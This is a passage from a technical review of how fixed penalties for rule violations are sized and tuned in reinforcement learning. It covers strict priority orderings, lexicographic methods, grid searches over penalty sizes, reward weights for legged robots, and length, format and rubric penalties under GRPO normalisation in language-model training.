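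When the agent controlled speed and steering directly, the rulebook had no clear effect. When the agent instead chose short trajectories for a controller to follow, it did well without the rulebook and better with it, though it still failed in some scenarios, mostly by returning to its lane too early. The agent's reward function received a signal from the simulator when an obstacle was near, so the experiment didn't test whether a car could recognise a justified exception by itself.

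### What strict priority costs

Strict priority means an agent never breaks a higher rule to avoid violations of lower rules, however many. Penalties can express this if each is larger than the greatest possible total loss from all lower rules.

Suppose an agent can break each rule up to 9 times per episode. Give the lowest rule a penalty of 1. It can cost the agent at most 9, so a penalty of 10 for the next rule is enough. Together, these two rules can cost at most $9 + 90 = 99$, so the third from the bottom needs 100. In general, the lowest $k$ rules can cost at most

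$$9\,(1 + 10 + \dots + 10^{k-1}) = 10^k - 1$$

and the rule above them needs a penalty of $10^k$. The penalties work like the digits of a decimal number, where a 1 in a higher place outweighs any number of 9s to its right. With ten rules, the highest penalty is $10^9$, a billion times the lowest.

If the agent can break each rule up to $N$ times, each rule's penalty must be $N + 1$ times the penalty of the rule ranked just below it. If a detector can register a violation at each of 999 steps, this factor is 1,000, and with ten rules the highest penalty is $10^{27}$ times the lowest. If every rule must also take priority over the task, even the lowest penalty must exceed the largest task return that the agent could gain from a violation.

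These factors guarantee that the higher-priority rule decides the comparison between two episodes with known numbers of violations. But training compares policies by their average violations per episode, which can differ by much less than one. If one policy breaks the top rule 0.01 fewer times per episode than another but breaks the next rule 9 more times, the top penalty must be more than 900 times the next one for the first policy to score higher. No factor works for every environment, because the difference in the top rule's average can be arbitrarily small.

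Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, limit the range by recording only whether a planned trajectory keeps or breaks each rule. Keeping rule $i$ of $N$ earns $a^{N-i+1}$, where $a$ is slightly above 2. Each rule is worth more than all lower-ranked rules combined, by enough to leave room for a small term that breaks ties between trajectories that keep the same rules. With $a = 2.01$ and six rules, the largest reward is about 33 times the smallest. With ten rules, the factor would be about 535 instead of a billion.

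Veer and colleagues tested this on a simulated car approaching a stationary vehicle. The rules, from highest to lowest priority, were to avoid a collision, not cross a solid line, not cross a dashed line, align with the lane, and obey two speed limits. The car moved into the next lane when there was a gap and used the shoulder when there wasn't. When it was slow enough to stop in time, it stopped, breaking the minimum-speed rule. The same reward produced all these choices without being retuned for each situation.

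Veer and colleagues' planner is given the road scene and searches for a good trajectory, so it avoids many of the difficulties of trial-and-error learning. Even so, they found that the reward had many local maxima, where no small change to the trajectory increases the reward although a better trajectory exists elsewhere. The planner therefore first compares $6^5 = 7{,}776$ rough trajectories and then refines the best one.

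Counting only whether a rule is broken also has a drawback, because an agent that has broken a rule once has no reason to stop, apart from the tie-breaker. If the delivery robot loses $w$ once per episode for touching the grass, crossing the whole lawn scores $10 - w$ and cutting the corner scores $8 - w$. Crossing the lawn scores 2 more whatever the value of $w$, so the robot will never cut the corner.

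### Why a wide range is hard to learn from

With penalties from 1 to $10^9$, a small error in judging the risk of breaking the top rule can outweigh the penalties for the lower ones. If the agent misjudges the probability of breaking the top rule by one in a million, its estimate of the score is off by 1,000. That equals the penalty for the seventh of the ten rules, so the error can cancel or outweigh the penalty for any of the bottom four.

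Rounding causes a similar loss. Neural networks commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced 64 apart near a billion, so adding a penalty of 1 to a total of that size leaves it unchanged.

Large penalties can also destabilise learning. Roy and colleagues found that when an agent takes a long time to discover how to keep a rule, an adaptive penalty can grow very large and cause very large policy updates. They rescale the weights on the task and all the rules so that they add up to 1. This limits the size of the updates but leaves little weight for the task when many rules have large penalties. Rescaling can't help with a billionfold range of penalties, because it doesn't change the ratios between them.

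Designers can use smaller ratios between weights, but then the ranking is no longer strict. Abouelazm and colleagues' 2025 reward arranges driving objectives in levels, and each level's weight is the weight of the level above times a constant $\beta$ below 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, two steps of full gain at one level offset one step of full loss at the level above. Abouelazm and colleagues also tune the weight for crashes and other episode endings by experiment.

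One reward design places progress at a higher level than many rulebooks do, because an agent may learn never to move if progress has the lowest weight. The design reduced collisions at simulated intersections by an average of 21% compared with baseline rewards. This doesn't show that the levels themselves helped, since the reward also included a new measure of risk.

### Ranking objectives without weights

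Lexicographic methods keep the objectives separate and rank them. The agent finds the policies that do best on the top objective, then picks those among them that do best on the second, and so on, so each objective only breaks ties left by the ones above it. Because no objective needs a weight, designers don't have to choose weights that span a factor of a billion.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to individual actions. The agent learns a separate estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of the future total for each objective $i$, with violations counting as negative rewards. Starting from all available actions, $\Delta_0$, it narrows the set step by step:

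$$\Delta_i = \{a \in \Delta_{i-1} : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in \Delta_{i-1}} Q_i(s,a') - \tau\}$$

It then picks at random from the actions that remain. The tolerance $\tau$ allows an action to remain if it is nearly as good as the best one.

The tolerance strongly affects which route the robot chooses. Suppose the delivery robot ranks the grass rule first, the lane rule second and task return third, and applies the procedure to whole routes. With no tolerance, the grass rule eliminates every option except the cycle lane and staying at the depot. The lane rule then eliminates the cycle lane, so the robot never delivers anything. With a tolerance of 0.2 violations, the footpath passes both rules and has the highest task return of the remaining options. Any tolerance from 0.1 to just below 1 gives the same result.

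A designer may find it easier to choose a tolerable number of violations than a penalty for them. But when the agent applies the tolerance $\tau$ at each step, small losses add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss on the top objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\tau$ for a discount factor of 0.99. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 discounted violations would then require a tolerance of 0.001 per decision. Their proof that the policy converges to an exactly lexicographic one requires a tolerance smaller than any difference between two actions' true values, and the designer usually can't know those differences in advance.

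Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier approaches as heuristics without guarantees and note that some fail to reach the goal. Skalse and colleagues do provide guarantees, but in one experiment their safest algorithm earned no task reward in a grid world with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent on 10% of steps. Two of their other algorithms were about as safe as existing constrained methods and earned more reward than any of those methods.

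In another test, a simulated car had to cross a busy intersection. Every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but the lexicographic ones still improved their reward for arriving. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. For a safety rule, the same result could equally be a reason not to deploy the car. A designer who had set a limit on collisions would at least know that the car had exceeded it.

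Learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives in their tests on randomly generated problems, which is encouraging for long lists of rules. Some of their algorithms use weights internally but adjust them during training.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, tested priorities in a driving simulator. Their agent ranks safety first, then keeping clear of risky situations, staying in lane, making progress and comfort. They warn that strict priority combined with noisy estimates can leave the car stationary, because a negligible gain in clearance outranks any amount of progress. Their agent therefore treats two actions as equal on an objective if the difference is within a tolerance. They compared it with an agent trained on a weighted sum of the same objectives, using three training runs of each. The table shows the percentage of successful crossings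 at unfamiliar intersections:

| Traffic density | Weighted sum | Priorities, tolerance 0.4 | Priorities, tolerance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 81.6 |
| 0.75 | 51.3 | 58.0 | 67.9 |
| 1.0 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 63.7 |

The priority agent clearly outperformed the weighted-sum agent in heavy traffic with the smaller tolerance, but barely did so at the highest density with the larger one. The method therefore replaces the weights with a tolerance that must also be chosen carefully. The weighted-sum agent used only one set of weights, taken from the 2025 design, and better weights might have narrowed the gap. Both agents were far from safe. At the highest density, the better priority agent collided in 35% of episodes and the weighted-sum agent in 54%.

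Unlike constrained methods, lexicographic methods don't require a limit on violations. This helps when a designer wants an agent to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how safe it can be. If the designer does have a limit, lexicographic methods can give up task return to reduce violations that were already within it.

### When separate tuning is safe

A designer can tune two penalties separately if the behaviours they affect don't influence each other. Suppose the office bans horns, and sounding the horn twice in the corridor would add 0.5 to the return from any delivery. The robot stops using its horn once the penalty for each use exceeds 0.25, whichever route it took outside. The horn penalty doesn't affect the choice of route either, because every delivery passes through the same corridor.

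Penalties can be tuned separately if the policy splits into parts that the agent can combine freely, each rule depends on only one part, and the task return is the sum of the parts' returns. The highest total score is then the sum of the parts' highest scores, and each penalty affects only the part its rule depends on. Sharing time, fuel or battery charge between parts breaks these conditions, because using less in one part leaves more for another. The option of abandoning the task also breaks them, because that decision depends on all the penalties together.

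If every limit is zero and the agent can do the task without any violations, the designer can also avoid tuning the penalties jointly by making each one large enough. For example, if the footpath had no accidents, it would be the best route with any grass penalty above 3 and any lane penalty above 1.33.

Before adding a rule, a designer can run the rule's detector on the existing policy. If the policy never breaks the new rule, a penalty of any size leaves its score unchanged and cannot raise any other policy's score. If the policy was the best before, it therefore still is, and the designer can keep it without retraining. The robot on the footpath would pass this test for the lane rule, but the robot in the cycle lane would fail it with three violations per episode, and the designer would have reason to recheck the grass penalty before relying on it.

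## How the work of tuning grows with the number of rules

If adding a rule can stop the penalties for older ones from working, a designer may have to choose all the penalty sizes together, and testing each combination takes at least one training run. Roy and colleagues measured how hard this search becomes in their simulated arena at Ubisoft, where an agent has to reach a goal while following up to three rules.

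### Searches with one, two and three rules

The agent had to look at a marker, stay out of lava and not run out of energy. These rules could be broken in at most 10%, 1% and 1% of steps, respectively. Roy and colleagues tried seven penalty sizes for each rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the task reward. They started with the marker rule, then added the lava rule, then the energy rule, and at each stage they trained one agent for every combination of penalty sizes.

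The table counts a combination as good if the agent kept every rule within its limit and also did well at the task:

| Rules | Training runs | Good combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many (sizes from 0.1 to 2) |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal, so all seven penalty sizes kept the agent within the limit for that rule, and only the largest hurt its performance. Avoiding lava interferes much more. With both rules, most agents either exceeded a limit or did the task badly. The two pairs of penalties that worked well were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1, where the first number is presumably the marker penalty, as in the reward function. With all three rules, no agent both stayed within the limits and reliably reached the goal.

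At 3 million steps per run, the search with three rules used more than a billion training steps. The arena has two more rules, about staying on the ground and keeping to a speed limit. The same search over all five would take 16,807 runs and 50 billion steps.

Roy and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that each added rule multiplies the number of combinations of penalty sizes and leaves fewer policies that satisfy all the limits. The second problem would make the task harder for any training method, not just for fixed penalties. They conclude that tuning rewards by hand "clearly does not scale" as tasks become more complex, though they accept that expert knowledge or other search strategies can reduce the work.

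### What these searches leave open

The rules differ in difficulty, but Roy and colleagues added them in only one order and did not report a search with the lava rule alone. If only one or two of the seven penalty sizes for the lava rule work without the marker rule, then much of the drop from one rule to two comes from the difficulty of the lava rule rather than the number of rules.

Roy and colleagues also trained only one agent for each combination. They repeated runs, with five random seeds, only for the agents with adaptive penalties. Two pairs of marker and lava penalties were good: 0.1 with 2, and 0.25 with 1. If the two penalties acted independently, 0.1 with 1 and 0.25 with 2 would have worked too, but neither was good when tested. Either the right size for one penalty depends on the other, or luck in training decided some of the results. Training several more agents on each of the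 four pairs would help to tell which.

A search of 343 runs can miss a good combination because the grid is coarse. Seven sizes between 0.1 and 10 are about a factor of 2.15 apart if they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the acceptable sizes for each rule span a factor of 1.5, for example from 1.2 to 1.8, and that this range could lie anywhere relative to the grid. The grid then has a 53% chance of hitting the range for one rule but only a 15% chance of hitting all three, so a search with three rules would usually miss a region that a designer could have used.

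The training length was also fixed at 3 million steps, whereas Roy and colleagues gave their adaptive-penalty agents 10 million steps to learn all five rules. Those agents learned to follow the rules and do the task only after Roy and colleagues added a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. Their success shows that suitable policies exist, but some of the 343 failures may have come from the difficulty of learning such a policy rather than from bad penalty sizes.

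Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reprints these searches, and its list of figures includes no larger one.

### The counting argument

The general argument that tuning becomes unmanageable has four premises:

- Each rule adds a penalty size.
- The designer has to choose the sizes jointly.
- Only a narrow range of sizes works for each rule.
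- Each test costs a training run.

With $m$ rules and $k$ candidate sizes per rule, there are $k^m$ combinations. If a share $p$ of the sizes works for each rule, a share $p^m$ of the combinations works for all of them, and a designer who picks combinations at random needs $1/p^m$ runs on average to find a good one:

| Rules | Combinations with 7 sizes per rule | Average runs if half the sizes work | Average runs if a fifth of the sizes work |
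|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 49 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 343 | 8 | 125 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 32 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 282,475,249 | 1,024 | 9,765,625 |

Mapping the whole grid, as Roy and colleagues did, means trying every combination. A designer can stop at the first good one, so the average number of random tries needed to find it is a better measure of the work in practice. That average depends on how wide the acceptable ranges are, not on how finely the designer divides the grid.

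However, these premises don't fit together well. The share $p^m$ is correct if the sizes that work for one rule don't depend on the other penalties. But then the designer has no reason to choose the sizes jointly, and tuning the rules one at a time takes $k \times m$ runs, which is 70 for ten rules instead of 282 million.

Even 70 runs are more than necessary. If the rules are independent, seven runs are enough for any number of rules, because each run measures the violation rate for every rule. The designer can use the smallest penalty for all the rules in the first run, the next smallest in the second, and so on, then pick for each rule the smallest penalty that kept its violations within the limit.

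When rules do interact, the share of good combinations can be smaller or larger than $p^m$. The delivery robot with fifteen tempting shortcuts had no workable combination of penalties, although each rule alone had a wide range of suitable penalties. But when two rules both forbid driving on the same lawn, a large enough penalty for one makes the size of the other almost irrelevant.

### When one number serves several rules

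A designer can use one large penalty for all the rules if every rule's limit on violations is zero and the agent can do the task without breaking any of them. The designer then has only one number to tune, however many rules there are. The main risk is that training fails when the penalty is large enough to enforce the rule the agent gains most by breaking.

Designers can also fix the ratios between penalties and adjust only their overall level. *Shape Your Body* (2026), a paper on designing walking robots, uses 19 penalties with different coefficients and multiplies them all by one number that changes during training. That leaves one number to adjust from run to run, but designers still have to choose the 19 coefficients.

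When rules share one penalty size and their limits are above zero, the designer can adjust that size to bring one violation rate exactly to its limit, but can't control the other rates separately. If the designer raises the penalty until the last rule is within its limit, the agent may give up task return to avoid violations of the other rules that their limits allowed.

### Halving the range

For a single rule, bisection works much better than a grid search. Each run tests the penalty size midway, on a logarithmic scale, between one that is too small and one that is too large. The seven-run search that Ramirez and colleagues used to make a neural network sparse worked this way, and it replicates an experiment from *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022).

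With seven runs, bisection narrows down the penalty size much further than a grid does. On Roy and colleagues' range from 0.1 to 10, two runs at the ends and five bisection steps leave a range whose ends differ by about 15%, while neighbouring sizes on a seven-point grid differ by more than a factor of two. But bisection relies on the violation rate falling steadily as the penalty grows, and a single unlucky run can send the search in the wrong direction.

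Tuning three rules one at a time, with seven runs each, takes 21 runs. If the rules interact, the designer has to start again at the first rule after tuning the last, because the first rule's penalty may no longer be the right size. Three such rounds would take 63 runs, still far fewer than the 343 needed to try every combination, but three rounds may not be enough.

A designer can also adjust all the penalties at once, because a run's violation rates show more than whether the combination passed or failed. Write $g(\mathbf{w})$ for the best score at penalty sizes $\mathbf{w} = (w_1,\dots,w_m)$ when the formula subtracts $w_i\,(C_i - d_i)$ for each rule. As with one rule, the right sizes $\mathbf{w}^*$ are those that make $g$ smallest. Suppose that a run at $\mathbf{w}$ finds the best policy for those sizes, with return $J_R$ and violation rates $C_i$. That policy can't score above the best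 at $\mathbf{w}^*$, so

$$J_R - \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i^*\,(C_i - d_i) \;\le\; g(\mathbf{w}^*) \;\le\; g(\mathbf{w}) = J_R - \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,(C_i - d_i)$$

and therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} (w_i^* - w_i)\,(C_i - d_i) \;\ge\; 0$$

With one rule, this means that if the agent exceeded the limit, the right penalty is no smaller than the one just tested. With several rules, each run eliminates all the combinations on one side of a plane. Take the delivery robot with a grass penalty of 0.5 and a lane penalty of 2, at which it crosses the lawn with four grass violations and no lane violations. If both limits are 0.5, the inequality becomes

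$$w_1^* \;\ge\; 0.5 + \frac{w_2^* - 2}{7}$$

so if the lane penalty stays at 2 or above, every grass penalty below 0.5 is out.

By a standard result in geometry, a designer who always tests the centre of gravity of the remaining region eliminates at least 37% of it with each run. With $m$ rules, the designer needs at most about $4.2\,m$ runs to shrink the region to the volume of one cell in a grid with seven equal steps per rule, which is 13 runs for three rules and 43 for ten. If every run finds the best policy, the work therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of rules, even when they interact.

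Real training runs often fall short of that. If training stops at a poor policy, the inequality can fail, and the designer may permanently discard the right sizes. Spoor and colleagues' results varied widely between agents trained with the same penalty, so a careful designer would average several runs before eliminating any sizes. Even with the right sizes, a policy that breaks the limits may score the same as one that stays within them.

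### How narrow the acceptable range is

The range of workable penalty sizes narrows as the designer tries to meet the limit more closely. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty sizes spanning six orders of magnitude. With the 14 smallest, the average stayed near 50% and reached only 54% at a size of 1. The six largest raised it to 75% or more.

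None of the 20 penalty sizes brought the classifier within one percentage point of the 70% target, but six (30%) satisfied the requirement as written. The fixed size that came closest to the target gave 74% accuracy, while a method with adaptive penalties reached 84% exactly at the target. Ramirez and colleagues think a finer search might find a better size between 1 and 2.15.

The argument that tuning work grows quickly is therefore strongest when a designer has several limits above zero and wants to use each of them fully. A designer who will accept some lost return in exchange for keeping the rules can choose from a wider range of penalty sizes. In the arena, even under a demanding standard, the largest good penalty for the marker rule was 20 times the smallest.

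### The price of a test

Results vary between training runs, so one run may not be enough to judge a combination. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, note that adjusting a single setting may require four more training repetitions. With five runs per combination, Roy and colleagues' largest search would have taken 1,715 runs.

Trying a combination of penalty weights can also take less work. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method, described earlier, trains one policy that takes the weights as an input. After training, the designer can try another combination by running some test episodes. But the policy is harder to train because it must learn suitable behaviour for a whole range of combinations, and each rule adds a dimension to that range.

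Designers can also add penalties to an agent that already works. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) first trains a controller for a walking robot, then fine-tunes it with extra penalties for moving its joints while standing still. With this approach, designers can test a new penalty without training from scratch.

### Searching at random

Random search has an advantage over a grid when one penalty matters much more than the others, as the lava penalty may in the arena. A grid of 49 pairs includes only seven sizes of each penalty, while 49 random pairs include 49. Model-based search fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next combination.

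An early example of random search comes from highway driving. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated car to decide when to change lanes and rewarded it for driving close to a desired speed. The car had to keep right when there was room and change lanes at most twice in ten seconds. A separate check blocked unsafe manoeuvres, so the penalties had to enforce only these two rules.

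Kalweit and colleagues sampled 50 pairs of penalty sizes and averaged ten training runs for each pair, with runs half the usual length to save computing time. The resulting cars were either fast with many violations or slow with few. Kalweit and colleagues see this as a sign that proper settings are hard to find.

If good combinations of penalty sizes make up 5.8% of the search space, fifty random samples have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whatever the number of rules. So good pairs were probably rarer than that, or there were none. The design of the penalties could explain this even if the number of rules played no part, because no choice of sizes could make the penalties match the rules exactly. The car lost reward for every lane change, although the rule allowed two in ten seconds, and for every lane between it and the right-hand edge, even in traffic that justified overtaking.

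### Walking robots with many penalties

The best evidence that designers can cope with many penalties comes from legged robots. Engineers train these robots' controllers in simulation with a reward that adds up many hand-weighted terms. Some terms reward the robot for following a commanded speed, and others penalise high torque, jerky movement or tilting. *Shape Your Body* lists 23 terms. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* uses 14 for a four-legged robot and 16 for a humanoid. Seven possible weights for each of 14 terms would give 678 billion combinations, so these designers can't have found their weights by exhaustive search.

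Published weights suggest that designers often start from numbers that already work, so they needn't repeat the whole search that produced them. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) and *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) both use a weight of 1.5 for following the commanded horizontal speed, 0.75 for the commanded turning speed and 2 for the penalty on vertical speed. The 2025 paper acknowledges taking its structure from earlier work. *Mind Your Steps* (2026), on a humanoid that places its feet accurately, specifies a few terms of its own and takes the other penalties from a published reward.

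Inherited weights carry over best between similar robots. *Bridging the Gap* has one table of weights for three quadrupeds from one manufacturer, but a separate table for each of two humanoids. *Efficient Learning of A Unified Policy For Whole-body Manipulation and Locomotion Skills* (2025), which trains legged robots that carry an arm, says designers need to tune the penalties for each kind of robot. *Shape Your Body* makes transfer easier by averaging penalties over a robot's joints or feet, so a robot with more joints doesn't automatically lose more reward.

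Designers also organise the terms so that they have less to balance at once. *SSR* (2026), on humanoids that cross rough ground, sorts its terms into groups for movement, foot placement and style, weighted 1, 0.25 and 0.2. A designer can change the importance of style with one number, though each term still has its own coefficient.

Raising penalties gradually helps when their full size would overwhelm an untrained robot. In *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025), the penalties on undesirable movement rise steadily from zero over the first 10,000 training steps and then stay constant, which gives the robot a chance to learn to move before they apply in full. *Shape Your Body* also sets the sum of most of its reward terms to zero whenever that sum would be negative. A robot then can't avoid future losses by falling over, but once the sum reaches zero,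 further violations add no penalty.

Even so, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) write in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that robot controllers often need ten or more reward terms, and that designing and tuning them often takes several months. The estimate is informal and comes from researchers proposing an alternative, but they build such controllers themselves. Their method turns more than ten requirements into constraints and keeps three reward terms, so they had to change only one coefficient across seven robots.

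An exhaustive search would take far longer than months. Ten terms with seven possible sizes each have about 282 million combinations, and testing them all at one training run per minute would take more than 500 years.

The success of these robots is weaker evidence about strict rules. Published tables list the final weights but not how many runs it took to find them, and failed projects rarely publish a table. Many of the terms are also preferences rather than strict limits. A designer who wants smoother movement may accept a wide range of results, most of which a limit of 1% would rule out.

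A grid search can find fixed penalties that work for two rules. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk forwards without tilting more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) sideways or lengthwise. Without penalties, it tilted by more than 30 degrees. With fixed penalties chosen by grid search, it exceeded the limits only three times in 25,000 steps, including the steps it took while learning.

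As a result, the robot walked at only about 0.3 metres per second, while the paper's own method, which adjusts the penalties during training, reached 0.6 with a similar number of violations. Two other fixed-weight methods, whose penalties rise steeply near the limits, led to violations much more often, even though their weights were also tuned by grid search.

### Which growth claim survives

Tuning tends to take more work as rules are added when the rules compete for the same actions or task return. Exponential growth is certain only for exhaustive search, because a grid includes every combination of penalty sizes. Random search also becomes exponentially slower if each added rule cuts the share of good combinations by a constant factor, but the evidence from the arena is too limited to establish that this happens.

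A designer who uses the measured violation rates to choose the next combination of weights can do far better than one who doesn't, and people have managed to tune more than a dozen weights for walking robots. Roy and colleagues' searches don't show how fast the work grows for such a designer. Researchers could measure this by adding the same rules in several orders, training several agents on each combination, and counting the runs a sensible search needs to find an acceptable policy.

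## Penalties for broken rules in the training of language models

Companies and researchers also use fixed penalties when they train language models with reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, and each answer it writes is an episode. A program or a second model scores the finished answer, then subtracts any penalties. Most of the rules apply to the whole answer, so violation rates in this section are per answer.

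### Common rules and their penalty sizes

Long answers take a lot of computation and may hit a hard cut-off. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a program can detect a long answer by counting them. *Magistral* (2025), a report by the company Mistral on its first reasoning model, lists every amount in its reward. An answer in the wrong format scores 0. The right format earns 0.1, and a correct solution earns another 0.9. As an answer approaches the maximum length, a penalty rises steadily from 0 to 0.1. Mistral took the shape of this penalty from DAPO, an earlier training algorithm, and gives no reason for choosing 0.1 as the maximum penalty.

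A correct solution adds 0.9 to the reward, and the full length penalty subtracts 0.1. Shortening an answer to avoid the full penalty therefore raises the expected reward if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than $0.1/0.9$, or about 11 percentage points.

*ConRub-Med* (2026) uses the same shape for medical questions, with a penalty that starts after 6,144 tokens and reaches its maximum of 1 at 8,192. In the 0-to-1 version of its reward, a perfect answer of 8,192 tokens scores no more than a short one that meets none of the criteria. *Read Before You Use* (2026) bases the penalty on the length of a reference answer. The penalty is zero up to twice that length, then rises to 0.5 at four times that length.

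Penalties for format errors vary even more. In *Magistral*, a format error lowers the reward by 0.1 if the solution is wrong and by 1 if it is right. *From Reasoning to Code* (2025), which trains models to write programs in Prolog, subtracts 0.5 when the model puts a query inside the block meant for code, because this can stop the program from running. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) gives a badly formatted answer a reward of −2 and a well-formatted one a reward between 0 and 1.

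Some models can also call tools, such as a search engine or a program that crops an image. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) borrows a penalty for excess calls from an earlier system, Pixel-Reasoner. The penalty is zero up to a set number of calls and grows by 1 with each further call. Designers don't always need such a penalty, since in the same paper ordinary training on image questions drove tool use towards zero. But Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, report a tool-use rate of 98% after standard training of their own model.

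*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) compares tool penalties of several sizes. Moderate penalties improved performance, while very large ones could reduce accuracy. The paper calls its method robust over a broad range of sizes, but the method weakens the penalty while the model is still inaccurate, so a plain fixed penalty may be more sensitive to its size.

### Rubrics that subtract points

Many questions have no single correct answer that a program can check. For these, a second model can grade answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) specify 7 to 20 criteria per question, with weights from 1 to 5 for desirable features and −1 or −2 for pitfalls. The instructions therefore fix the range of penalties before training begins.

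*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard way of turning the grades into a reward:

$$R = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, which is negative for a pitfall, and $s_i$ is 1 if the answer fits the criterion and 0 otherwise. Clipping raises any negative result to 0, so another fault can't lower the score of an answer that already scores 0.

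A model that loses 2 points for a pitfall can regain them by meeting one more criterion worth 2. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) argues that this encourages padding, because rubrics list many things to include and few to avoid, so each extra sentence may earn points while errors lose few. It proposes having a language model raise the weights on things to avoid until breaking one of these criteria loses at least as many points as the answer could gain by meeting more of the others. The delivery robot's penalty had to satisfy the same condition. For serious faults, the new weight may be several times the highest weight in the original rubric.

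*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids choosing a penalty size for the worst faults by setting the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. But if every answer to a question fails this test, they all score zero, and the reward doesn't distinguish answers that nearly passed from much worse ones.

### What group normalisation does to a penalty

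The size that a designer writes into the reward may have little to do with its effect on training. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. It then calculates an advantage for each answer $i$ from its reward $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

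Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one correct answer in a group of four breaks a rule:

| Group | Penalty | Correct, keeps the rule | Correct, breaks the rule | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct | 0.01 | 0.58 | −1.73 | – |
| Four correct | 1 | 0.58 | −1.73 | – |
| Two correct, two wrong | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 | −1.00 |
| Two correct, two wrong | 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

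When all four answers are correct, the only difference between their rewards is the penalty of $w$ on one of them. The standard deviation is then $\sqrt{3}\,w/4$, and dividing by it cancels $w$, so a penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. In the mixed group, the standard deviation comes mostly from differences in correctness, so a penalty of 0.01 has almost no effect.

Breaking the rule lowers an answer's advantage by $w/\mathrm{std}(r)$ relative to an otherwise equal answer. With $w = 0.01$, the reduction is 2.31 in the first group and 0.02 in the second, more than a hundredfold difference. The effect also depends on how rare violations are. If all 16 answers in a group are correct and only one breaks the rule, its advantage is −3.87, whatever the size of the penalty.

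Implementations usually add a small constant, typically $10^{-8}$, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A constant this small makes no practical difference to a penalty of 0.01.

A fixed penalty can therefore become stronger during training. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, only 12.5% of groups of four answers are all correct or all wrong. At 90% accuracy, the share is 66%. A small penalty has its full effect in these groups, so it affects the model more as accuracy improves.

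Yan and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that a mild penalty can't stop needless tool calls on easy questions, because its effect on the advantage shrinks to zero as its weight falls. Their derivation divides by the spread in accuracy rewards, so it holds only when that spread isn't zero, as on questions the model gets right only some of the time. If every answer is correct and properly formatted, even a tiny penalty for extra calls has its full effect, and this happens most on easy questions.

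*Magistral* subtracts the group's mean but divides by a standard deviation taken over many groups. If that standard deviation were 0.4, a length penalty of 0.1 on one of four correct answers would give that answer an advantage of about −0.19 instead of −1.73. The size of the penalty then affects the advantage, even on easy questions.

### Adding a penalty under a shared denominator

Group normalisation also creates a new way for rules to interact. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that adding all the rewards and penalties before normalising them changes the weight of each to

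$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of component $k$ within the group and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is the spread of the combined reward. Raising one penalty changes $\sigma_{\text{total}}$, and with it the effective weight of everything else.

Suppose a group of eight answers contains every combination of being right or wrong, keeping or breaking rule 1, and keeping or breaking rule 2. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and breaking rule 1 subtracts 1. With no penalty for breaking rule 2, breaking rule 1 lowers an answer's advantage by 1.41. Adding a penalty of 3 for breaking rule 2 shrinks that reduction to 0.60.

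The reward for correctness shrinks by the same factor, so the balance between correctness and rule 1 is unchanged within this group. But the model now learns less about both from this group, while groups without violations of rule 2 count as much as before. If the model tends to break both rules on the same questions, adding the penalty for rule 2 weakens the penalty for rule 1 on the questions where it is needed most.

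### Normalising each reward separately

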